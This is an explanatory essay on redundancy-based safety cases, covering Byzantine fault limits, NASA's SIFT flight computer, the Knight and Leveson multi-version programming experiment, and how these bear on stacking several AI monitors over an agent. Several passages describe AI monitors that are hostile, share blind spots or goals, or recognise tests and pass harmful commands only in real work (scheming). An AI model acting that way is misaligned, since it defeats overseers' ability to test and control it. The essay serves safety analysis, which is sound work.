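# How redundancy-based safety cases justify the number of components they assume can fail

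## What a redundancy argument claims and which number it rests on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, and it has since spread to carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, took it up much later. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that a developer should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because it is hard to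 make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into an argument, the evidence for it, an objective (the system is safe enough) and a scope (the conditions in which the argument holds). It requires the writer to state the assumptions clearly. Feakins et al. would add a requirement about time.

Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases are made at release and argue that testing found nothing wrong. They contrast this with older industries, where the argument starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. The difference matters for any assumption about how many parts can fail, because designers settle that assumption early and the parts keep changing afterwards.

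Redundancy means giving several components the same protective job, so that the system survives when some of them fail. A component can be a model, a rule engine, a pump or a person. AI developers usually call this "defence in depth". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes stacking interventions "to create safety through redundancy", and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists the layers: training the model to behave well, sandboxes (closed computing environments), safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. Developers who make this argument accept that every layer is imperfect, but claim that harm requires several layers to fail at once. They also claim that this is very unlikely, and they need a number to support that.

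### Five monitors and one multiplication

Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a model that acts on its own through software, run commands on the company's servers. Five monitors check each command before it runs, and each approves or rejects it. Each monitor wrongly approves 10% of harmful commands, an error called a false approval. The 10% is invented for easy arithmetic.

The usual next step is to assume that the monitors fail independently, meaning that one monitor's failure makes no other failure more likely, so the probabilities multiply. The chance that all five approve the same harmful command is then 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

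A majority vote fails more often, because three mistaken monitors are enough. There are ten ways to pick which three of the five err, five ways to pick four, and one way for all of them to err:

- exactly three wrong: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- exactly four wrong: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- all five wrong: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

The sum is 0.00856, so a majority is wrong about 0.86% of the time. Letting any single objection block the command is over 800 times safer on these figures, but it also blocks more good commands. If each monitor rejected 10% of good commands, again independently, at least one monitor would object to 41% of them, while a majority would block only 0.86%, so a company that wants a usable agent has a reason to prefer the majority vote.

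The company could measure the 10% by testing each monitor alone, but those tests can't justify multiplying the five failure rates, because the multiplication assumes that the monitors fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this assumption matters, using ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together with probability 0.0000000001. If they always fail in the same conditions, the probability is 0.1, and nine of the ten add no protection. Dung and Mai also compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, and concluded that three of the cheapest share almost all their failure modes. The comparison is theoretical, and they call it exploratory, so it gives a reason to doubt independence but doesn't quantify the overlap.

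Engineers of distributed computer systems, in which several machines do one job, once had a fairly simple reason to assume that the machines fail independently. Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, wrote that the physical and electrical isolation of the processors ensures this. Separate machines with separate power supplies do protect against a burnt-out chip, but they protect less against a bug in software that every machine runs. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, point out that server faults cluster around software updates, sudden changes in workload and newly discovered vulnerabilities. Five AI monitors could run on physically and electrically isolated machines and still have learned the same blind spot from the same training data.

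### How many components each task needs

A redundancy argument can also use a fault limit instead of probabilities. The designer assumes that at most *f* of the system's *n* components are untrustworthy at the same time. An untrustworthy component may do anything, including send false information to different parties or cooperate with other faulty components. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault. The number of components the system needs to tolerate *f* such faults depends on the task.

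| Task | Condition | Largest *f* with five monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a harmful action when any one component objects | *n* ≥ *f* + 1 | 4 |
| Settle a checkable fact by majority vote | *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1 | 2 |
| Reach agreement among parties that may lie differently to each other | *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 | 1 |

Where any objection blocks, a harmful command needs approval from everyone. If at most *f* monitors are untrustworthy and there are *f* + 1, at least one is sound, and it objects. This guarantee covers harm only. A single untrustworthy monitor can bring all work to a halt by objecting to everything. (Schneider also derives a requirement of *f* + 1, for a different situation: machines that stop detectably when they fail and never give a wrong answer. There one survivor is enough because any output that appears is correct.)

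A majority vote works only if the sound components outnumber the others. With 2*f* + 1 voters, *f* of them untrustworthy, the *f* + 1 sound voters win if they agree. The vote is therefore restricted to checkable facts, such as whether a command deletes a backup, because every sound monitor can find the answer. If five monitors vote instead on whether a command looks suspicious, the three sound ones may split two to one, and the two hostile ones then decide the outcome.

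Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, noticed that a few traitors can decide the vote when the loyal voters are almost evenly divided. They accepted this because neither decision could then be called bad. That is reasonable for generals who differ over whether to attack, but it seems much less reasonable when the voters are judging a harmful command that is hard to recognise, because one of the two verdicts is wrong.

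The largest requirement, 3*f* + 1, comes from the same paper. Lamport and his co-authors imagined a commander who sends an order to lieutenants, where any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the commander's order. Three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, cannot guarantee this if one of them is a traitor. If the first lieutenant receives the order "attack" and the second reports having received "retreat", either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders. The first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases, and so has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who receives "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

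Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what order they received, and each follows the majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they reach the same result. The proof for larger groups reduces them to the three-general case. If a method let 3*f* generals agree despite *f* traitors, three generals could use it to agree despite one traitor, with each playing the part of a third of the group. Since three generals can't do this, no such method exists.

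Lamport and colleagues showed that if nobody can forge or alter a signed message, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are, because a commander who signs two conflicting orders leaves proof of it. If one trusted program sends the five monitors the same command and counts their votes, the monitors don't need to agree among themselves, and 2*f* + 1 is enough. However, the monitors can't compensate if that program fails.

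All three conditions take *f* as given. Each is a theorem about what follows if no more than *f* components are untrustworthy, and mathematics alone can't establish whether that assumption holds. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes four parallel AI modules, the number needed to tolerate one arbitrary failure. Schneider says only briefly how to choose the limit, noting that designers typically base it on statistics about component reliability. He still preferred stating a limit to giving an average time between failures, because a limit makes explicit what the system needs in order to work. If more than *f* components fail, the system may keep working, but nobody can guarantee it.

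### Three quantities behind "10% untrustworthy"

People use phrases such as "the untrustworthy fraction" to mean at least three different things, and the meaning can change within a safety case without anyone noticing.

The fault limit is a worst-case count. It allows up to *f* components to be faulty, in whatever combination does the most damage, and rules out *f* + 1. Giving each component a failure probability instead does not rule out any number of failures. If each of the five monitors errs on 10% of harmful commands, independently, then more than one of them errs on 8.1% of those commands and more than two on 0.86%. Setting *f* = 2 in effect treats that 0.86% as zero.

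Frank and colleagues worked out this difference for protocols that keep records identical across several servers. One of them, Raft, handles crashes and tolerates one failure among three servers. Judged by its fault limit, it is safe. If each server has a 1% chance of failure, it is safe and able to continue 99.97% of the time, and nine servers with an 8% chance of failure each do equally well. A fault count can also hide an improvement. In PBFT, a protocol built for Byzantine faults, *f* = 1 with either four or five servers, but the fifth cuts the chance of an unsafe state from about 0.06% to 0.001%, while slightly raising the chance that the system stalls. These calculations assume independent faults, which Frank and colleagues argue are unrealistic, so the percentages illustrate the method better than they predict how any real installation would perform.

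Frank and his co-authors would extend probabilities to trust between people and organisations, with a low figure for a long-standing contractual partner and a high one for members from an enemy state. It is less clear where such figures would come from, because there is no obvious counterpart for intentions to the logs of disk failures that data centres keep.

The remaining quantity, the share of deployed copies that are hostile, describes a population. If the company draws its five monitors at random from a large and varied pool of models, 10% of them hostile, a hostile majority turns up 0.86% of the time, by the same sum as before. Suppose instead that the monitors are five copies of one model, and that there is a 10% chance training gave that model hostile goals. If the copies share those goals, either none or all of them are hostile, and the chance of a hostile majority is 10%. Shares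 in between are also possible, for instance when an attacker controls some of the machines. "10% of our monitors may be untrustworthy" could describe any of these situations, but a hostile majority is more than ten times as likely in the second as in the first.

### Hostile components and fooled ones

A hostile component works against the system's purpose, either because an attacker controls it or because it has goals of its own. A fooled component works as designed but gives a wrong verdict because its input was false or the case was hard. The harmful command runs in both cases, but a safety case needs different evidence for each.

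The theory of fault limits mostly concerns faulty components, which Schneider defines as those whose behaviour departs from their specification. A monitor that has been fooled may still meet its specification. If five sound monitors receive the same falsified log, they may all approve the same harmful command with *f* equal to zero. Lamport and his co-authors acknowledged this gap. Their method guarantees that all sound processors use the same input value, but a broken sensor can still supply a meaningless one. They recommended several separate input devices for anything important.

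They also distinguished random malfunction from what they called malicious intelligence, such as a perfectly good processor operated by someone who wants to cause disruption. That processor would pass a hardware check. Simple scrambling of messages can make accidental forgery by random faults as unlikely as the designer wishes, but preventing forgery by an intelligent opponent is a problem in cryptography.

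The two kinds differ even more under testing. If hard cases fool a monitor 10% of the time, it will approve roughly 100 of 1,000 test commands known to be harmful, and the tester can put its error rate at 10%, give or take about two percentage points. The estimate holds for commands like those in the test, and an attacker will look for others, but the test does reveal the weakness. A hostile monitor that recognises the test can reject all 1,000 and wait to approve a harmful command in real work. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) calls this kind of conduct scheming, in which an AI system hides its true capabilities and objectives while covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A clean test record is therefore good evidence that a monitor is not easily fooled, but much weaker evidence that it is not scheming. How much weaker depends on whether the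 monitor can tell a test from real work.

So if the 10% in the running example came from testing, it measures how often a monitor is fooled. It gives little information about how many of the five might be hostile, and the fault limit has to cover hostile monitors too. If two are hostile, the number that a majority of five is supposed to tolerate, a harmful command passes whenever at least one of the other three is fooled, which happens 27% of the time. Some designs replace the single number with a list of which components might fail together, and that list needs a justification too. Whether the component is an aircraft computer, a reactor pump, a key holder or an AI monitor, we need to ask what evidence set the limit and what would show it to be wrong.

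## How aircraft flight computers set the limit from hardware failure rates

Aircraft computers are the clearest case of a justified fault limit, because engineers can estimate how often a machine breaks and calculate how many are likely to break in one flight. The theory of Byzantine faults also began with work on them. In the 1970s NASA was studying airliners that would burn less fuel by flying with much smaller stability margins, so their safety would depend on constant corrections from computers. Airliners already carried computers, but the crew could take over from one that failed or do without it. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978), short for Software Implemented Fault Tolerance, describes the computer that the research institute SRI International designed for NASA for this more demanding role.

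### A target that no test could confirm

The design goal for the SIFT flight computer was a failure rate of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour over a ten-hour flight. Wensley and colleagues adopted this frequently quoted requirement, reasoning that the computer should be about as reliable as other parts of the aircraft. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years, so no test programme could confirm such a rate. The team concluded that they would have to prove SIFT's reliability mathematically.

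SIFT's designers estimated that a single main processor would fail about once in 10,000 hours. SIFT had not been built yet, so they counted the processor's active components and applied typical reliability figures for similar hardware. A manufacturer can check this rate, unlike the target, because 100 machines running for 1,000 hours each should produce about ten failures. The redundancy argument then assumes that processors fail independently, and uses the measurable rate to calculate a system failure rate that nobody can measure.

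SIFT ran each critical task on several processors, usually three, and any processor that needed the result read all the copies and took the majority. A processor could read the others' memories but write only to its own, so a broken one could not corrupt data elsewhere. When copies disagreed, the processor recorded an error. A supervising program, which also ran on several processors with voting, removed a unit from service once at least two others had reported it as faulty. The program gave that unit's tasks to the remaining processors.

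Removing faulty units in flight can let a system survive more failures. In a group of three processors, the two working ones can outvote a broken one, and if a spare replaces it before the next failure, the group can outvote that one too. Wensley and colleagues treated a five-processor system as out of spares only when fewer than two working processors remained. The greater danger was a second failure during the changeover, which they pessimistically assumed would always bring down the whole system. At their estimated failure rate, the chance that one of five processors breaks during a ten-hour flight is about 0.005, and the chance that one of the other four breaks in any given hour after that is 0.0004. The target allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ for the whole flight, so SIFT would have about 18 seconds to deal with a broken processor.

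### Three clocks and one liar

SIFT's processors had to keep their clocks within about 50 microseconds of each other. The traditional method used three clocks, each of which regularly read the other two and set itself to the median. This seemed to tolerate one faulty clock, because the median would either belong to a good clock or fall between two good ones. In a later note on the 1980 agreement paper, Lamport recalled that people had generally assumed a three-processor system could tolerate one faulty processor.

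The assumption holds only if the faulty clock shows the same time to every other clock. Suppose clocks A and B are good, with A slightly ahead, and C is faulty. A reads C as slightly ahead of A, while B reads C as slightly behind B. Each good clock's own time is then the middle of the three, so neither makes a correction, and A and B drift apart until the system fails. A degraded electrical pulse could cause this, because no two detectors register a weak pulse at exactly the same moment. Wensley and colleagues credited Earl Migneault of NASA with first alerting them to problems with the obvious solutions, and their colleague Marshall Pease with a proof that three clocks are not enough.

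They took such an odd failure seriously because they required the system to survive any condition whose probability they could not quantify, however implausible it seemed. They had a figure for how often a processor would break, but none for how it would then behave, so they estimated the number of failures and assumed the worst about the behaviour. Much of the later work on Byzantine faults also assumes worst-case behaviour, but has no comparable estimate of the number of failures.

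*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) extended the result from clocks to any value that one processor holds and the others need, such as a sensor reading. As with the three generals, if a faulty processor C reports 1 to A and 2 to B, neither A nor B can tell whether C or the other processor is faulty, so A has to record 1 and B has to record 2. The paper also showed that no number of further exchanges helps, because C can keep sending each processor messages consistent with its first report.

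Lamport and colleagues showed in their 1982 paper that approximate agreement, which is all that clocks need, requires just as many loyal members as exact agreement. Their example was a group of generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of each other. Lamport chose a story about generals to draw attention to the problem. In a note on the paper, he explained that a puzzle about dining philosophers had brought another computing problem more attention than it deserved, and that this one deserved the attention. He also thought that SIFT was perhaps most notable for having produced the generals problem.

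### From a failure rate to a fault limit

The agreement papers take *f* as given, but SIFT's target and failure rate are enough to derive one. To keep the sum simple, suppose that nothing removes or replaces a broken computer during the flight. At one failure per 10,000 hours, each computer has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in ten hours. Four computers can tolerate one Byzantine fault, so the limit breaks if two fail. There are six possible pairs, and the chance is about 6 × 0.001², or 6 × 10⁻⁶. The same calculation for larger systems gives:

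| Computers (*n*) | Fault limit (*f*) | Chance that more than *f* fail in ten hours | Within the target of 10⁻⁸ per flight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | No |
| 7 | 2 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | No |
| 10 | 3 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Yes |

The target and the failure rate together determine that *f* = 3. If the computers failed ten times as often, meeting the same target would require *f* = 5 and sixteen computers; if they failed a tenth as often, *f* = 2 and seven computers would be enough. The limit is justified because a critic can say which input is wrong, and anyone can then calculate how much the error matters.

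The derivation requires a fixed exposure time as well as a failure rate. An aircraft lands after ten hours, and engineers can check every computer before the next flight. Wensley and colleagues counted any failure this check missed as if it had happened in the air. If checks missed broken computers for ten flights in a row, the exposure would be 100 hours, and the chance of exceeding *f* = 3 would rise from 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

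It also needs units that fail separately. Wensley and colleagues believed that SIFT's physical design stopped hardware faults from spreading between processors and buses (the shared data lines). They also expected that careful electrical design, and running the same task at slightly different times on different processors, would stop brief disturbances from corrupting several copies at once. These engineering judgements can be wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. Kopetz (2004) warned designers about shared power supplies, oscillators, earthing and timing sources, any of which can invalidate the assumption of independence. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, the Honeywell engineer Kevin Driscoll described a military system with three redundant trays of electronics inside one "bullet-proof" enclosure. A capacitor in one tray exploded, and sharp pieces of its plastic casing went through the other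 two trays and disabled them.

Hardware failure rates also leave out design errors that every unit shares. Wensley and colleagues knew of no satisfactory way to estimate the probability that a program is incorrect, so their reliability figures assume that the software is correct, and they then set out to prove that it was. By 1978 they had a proof for a simplified model of SIFT but had not yet shown that the real programs and hardware matched it. An Airbus A330 that landed at Taipei in 2020 lost all three of its primary flight control computers at once and stopped 30 feet before the end of the runway. The official Taiwanese report, summarised by Daniels (2021) in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, found that the paired command and monitoring channels inside those computers were not synchronised closely enough.

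### Byzantine faults in real equipment

Two decades after the generals paper, many engineers still regarded Byzantine faults as a theoretical curiosity. Driscoll and three co-authors argued in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (2003) that the people who design and maintain highly dependable systems did not understand the problem well enough. They defined a Byzantine fault in practical terms as any fault that presents different symptoms to different observers, which can happen without intent by any part of the system.

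On 13 May 2008, while crews were loading fuel for Space Shuttle mission STS-124, one of the four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the others, and the launch team had to stop the countdown. During troubleshooting, the remaining two computers began to disagree with each other too. According to NASA's *Test Stories*, a page that Driscoll edited, the fault was a cracked diode in a separate box that sent data to the four computers, none of which was faulty. The crack turned the diode into a capacitor, which weakened some of the signals, and the computer with the least sensitive receiver lost them first. As the crack widened, the others lost them too.

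The shuttle's four computers should have been enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault. NASA blames the fault-handling software, which its designers had not built correctly for such faults. All four computers disagreed although none was broken, so a safety case that counted broken computers would have recorded no failures. There had been a warning decades earlier, when a technician in a laboratory fitted the wrong resistors to a data line. The reflected signals formed a standing wave, and the computers split two against two depending on where they were connected to the line.

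Researchers also produced such faults on purpose by irradiating a controller chip for TTP/C, a data bus developed for cars and later used in aerospace, over many thousands of test runs. In some runs, the damaged chip sent messages slightly too early. Chips with fast clocks accepted these messages, chips with slow clocks rejected them, and the two groups stopped communicating. TTP/C makes chips in the smaller group shut down, which works if the fault is brief. But in several tests, the fault persisted and kept dividing the remaining chips until the system failed. Later versions of the controller have more protection against such faults.

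Driscoll concluded from the shuttle case that any mechanism for voting out suspect units is inherently dangerous, because a Byzantine fault can lead working units to vote each other out. SIFT relied on such a mechanism. Its designers showed that one faulty unit would never cause the system to treat a working one as faulty, but the proof covers only one fault at a time and assumes that the programs match the design.

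These cases also cast doubt on expert judgement as a source for the limit. Driscoll estimates that a designer halfway through a forty-year career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems. A designer who has never seen a particular failure in 5,000 hours can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 1,700 hours, which is hundreds of thousands of times higher than one in a billion hours.

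### Attackers and periodic recovery

The SIFT derivation treats failures as random events that occur at a constant rate. An attacker, however, chooses when to act and which computer to attack, and can wait until one is already down for repair. An attacker who succeeds against one computer is also much more likely to succeed against an identical one. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a working exploit during some period, and the exploit works on all ten computers in the table. The chance of exceeding *f* = 3 is then 1 in 1,000, nearly five million times higher than for random failures, even though each computer is as likely to fail as before.

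Gaertner (2003), in *Byzantine Failures and Security*, used the term "assumption coverage" for the probability that the assumed limit holds in practice. Engineers can calculate this probability for hardware faults, but it is difficult to calculate for attacks. Gaertner proposed estimating a system's reliability against attackers of different strengths. That seems better than a single figure, though someone still has to decide how strong the likely attacker is. The proof that ten machines survive three arbitrary faults remains valid against attackers, but there is no longer a reason to expect at most three faults.

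Computer scientists nevertheless applied the theory to security. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a method for running an online service on several replicas, servers that each keep a copy of the same data and process the same requests. Castro and Liskov expected such methods to become more important because malicious attacks and software errors were becoming more common. Unlike a ten-hour flight, an online service has no fixed end. If nobody repairs the replicas, an attacker can take over one this year and another next year, and the number of faulty replicas will eventually exceed a limit of one in four.

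Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, addressed this by restoring each replica periodically, even when it shows no sign of a fault. The system can then survive any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the replicas become faulty within one short window. A system with four replicas can therefore tolerate one faulty replica per window, rather than one over its whole lifetime.

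Recovery makes a large difference even for random faults. Suppose four replicas fail independently, each once in 10,000 hours on average, and a restart repairs every failure. Without recovery, the chance that at least two have failed by the end of a year is about 80%. If all four restart every hour, the chance that at least two are ever failed at the same time during the year is about 0.05%, because they must fail within the same hour. SIFT's designers used a similar idea when they tried to minimize the changeover time after a failure.

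Against an attacker, the benefit of recovery depends on how long it takes to capture a second replica. If each break-in takes a week of separate work, daily recovery should keep the number of captured replicas low. If one exploit works on all four, the attacker can capture them all between recoveries, and can do so again after every restart unless someone has fixed the weakness. Recovery also needs a sound copy to restore. Restarting an AI monitor would remove an intruder's changes to the running program, but it would reload the same trained model, including any hostile goals it acquired in training.

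## The 27-version software experiment and what it did to the independence assumption

SIFT's designers had to assume that the software was correct, because they couldn't estimate the chance that it was wrong. If every computer runs the same faulty program, they all make the same mistake, so extra computers don't help. In 1978 Chen and Avizienis proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, all the programs run on each input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. Supporters then calculated reliability much as engineers did for hardware. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, a majority fails on about three inputs in a million.

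Some supporters concluded that each program didn't need to be as reliable as a program working alone, which would save money on testing. Someone even suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used a similar pair for signals around Gothenburg.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

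*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) described the first experiment designed to test whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. Of the 26 who returned a questionnaire, fourteen were undergraduates, eight master's students and four doctoral students. Their work experience in computing ranged from none to more than ten years.

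The task was to program a simplified anti-missile system. Each program received up to 100 points representing radar echoes, checked 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and then decided whether to launch an interceptor. It output 241 yes-or-no values, most of them intermediate results, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any value was wrong or the program crashed. They also rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities that an earlier experiment elsewhere had exposed, since such ambiguities can lead every programmer into the same mistake.

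The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other, though they could consult textbooks. Each program had to pass 200 random test inputs. Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million test cases. They estimated that a million inputs represented about twenty years of operation, because each input stood for an unusual event on the radar.

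The programs were good. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times in a million. But they failed together far more often than their individual failure rates imply:

| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs expected if failures are independent | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 | 126 | 551 |
| Exactly 3 | 0.5 | 343 |
| 4 or more | 0.001 | 361 |

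Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the number expected if failures were independent. Under independence, the standard deviation would be about 11, so 1,255 is about 100 standard deviations too high. Knight and Leveson had set a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations for rejecting independence at 99% confidence.

The 3,000 miles between the two groups of programmers did little to make their programs fail independently. One Virginia program failed on 2,297 inputs and one Irvine program on 936. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about two of the same inputs, but they did so on 325. In the preliminary analysis, every fault shared by several programs appeared at both universities.

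About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Yet this shared mistake caused two or more programs to fail on the same input only eight times. Other programmers overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. As a result, one of their programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 inputs where the second failed.

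### The objections and the 1990 reply

Supporters of N-version programming, mainly Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them in turn in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

Avizienis dismissed the experiment as casual programming by students, and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, against 27% in one of Kelly's own experiments, although they conceded that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. They also knew of no data showing that better testing reduces shared faults. In a study by Shimeall and Leveson, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. This seems plausible,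 since testers may overlook the same cases that programmers do.

The critics also pointed to a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six teams wrote programs in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of these faults was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that this experiment had not tested independence. A vote compares outputs, so it matters whether programs fail on the same input, and different faults can make them do so. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, many of the coincident failures came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs.

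Joseph argued that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the wrong programs agree with each other; if they all differ, the system can detect that it has no majority. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that must keep working has still failed if it produces no answer. Joseph's point matters where stopping is safe, as with the Gothenburg signals, which turned red when the two programs disagreed. It matters less in this experiment, because two programs that are both wrong about the same yes-or-no value necessarily agree. A recount that took the vote separately on each value gave identical results.

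The complaint that the programs were small and written by students is harder to dismiss, but it also applies to the critics' experiments. A group that included Kelly and was led by David Eckhardt of NASA later tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs, and also found that the failures were not independent (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*).

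Knight and Leveson rejected independence for one problem. Their critics suggested a broader conclusion, but they did not say that N-version programming was useless. In their data, majority voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from about 700 per million to about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one, so a safety case that multiplied the individual rates would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

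More testing can't easily repair such a safety case when the reliability target is extreme. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the reliability such software needs, because the tests would take far too long, as they would have for SIFT's target.

### Why programmers who never meet make the same mistakes

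Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered an explanation that requires no contact between the programmers. They consider all the programs that competent teams might write from a specification. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the share of those programs that fail on it, so a hard input has a high θ(*x*). Eckhardt and Lee model two separately written programs as two random draws from this collection, so the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)².

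The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs, written E[θ²]. The usual multiplication instead averages first and squares afterwards, giving (E[θ])². The two differ by the variance of θ:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance in difficulty across inputs is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So whenever difficulty varies, two independently written programs fail together more often than multiplying their failure probabilities predicts.

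Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, 10% of possible programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on the rest. The average program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. Multiplication puts the chance of a double failure at 0.001², or one in a million. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, because a failure by the first program reveals that the input was hard. The second program's chance of failing is then 10% rather than 0.1%. The same numbers give:

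| Arrangement | Failure probability if independent | Actual failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Both of two programs | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Majority of three | 0.000003 | 0.00028 |
| Majority of five | 0.00000001 | 0.000086 |

Voting among five still makes the system about twelve times more reliable than a single program. Independence predicts an improvement of 100,000 times.

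Eckhardt and Lee also asked when several versions are better than one, and whether adding more always helps. Adding more can hurt if there are inputs on which most programs fail. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. A system that receives many such inputs is better off with one program than with five.

Under the same model, variation in difficulty alone could have produced the excess of shared failures in the 1986 experiment, because Knight and Leveson's test assumed that each program had the same chance of failing on every input. Their result suggests that keeping teams apart is not enough to make their programs fail independently, since the teams still have to solve the same hard cases. It doesn't show that the students copied each other or had the same teachers.

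### When different methods can do better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws both programs from the same collection. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if the teams have to use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the chance that both programs fail becomes:

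E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, measures whether the same inputs are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. If inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the programs fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

In the earlier example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard for each method, and each program again has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input. If the methods find exactly the same inputs hard, both programs fail on one input in 10,000. If they have no hard inputs in common, they never fail together. They fail together as often as independent programs would when 1% of the inputs that are hard for A are also hard for B, so doing better than independence requires a smaller overlap. This condition seems demanding, and it would be difficult to check without already knowing which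 inputs are hard.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applied the covariance formula to an AI model that writes code and another that checks it. Ghanem proposed that an organisation could measure how often the checker misses the writer's flaws and divide that by how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. If a checker misses 30% of the writer's flaws and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence, and a lower ratio would be better than independence. Ghanem ran no experiment, and expects the ratio to depend on the type of flaw and to change whenever either model does.

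### Programs written by language models

Language models make N-version programming easier because they can write hundreds of versions in the time a student needs for one. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used them to test the independence assumption again on a much larger scale. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 competition-style problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. Three styles of prompt were used, which were a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model made five attempts for every combination of language and prompt style, giving 900 programs per problem.

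Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among the rest. Average reliability, measured as the chance of solving a problem completely, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Voting among three programs gave 43% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, and voting among five gave 44%.

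The choice of model mattered most. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the predicted improvement. Mixing programming languages helped a little. Mixing prompts hardly helped, since groups with a single style of prompt achieved 42% and mixed groups 44%. If monitoring resembles programming in this respect, a company that gives five copies of one model five different sets of instructions should expect little extra protection. Separate experiments are needed to test whether AI monitors share their errors in this way.

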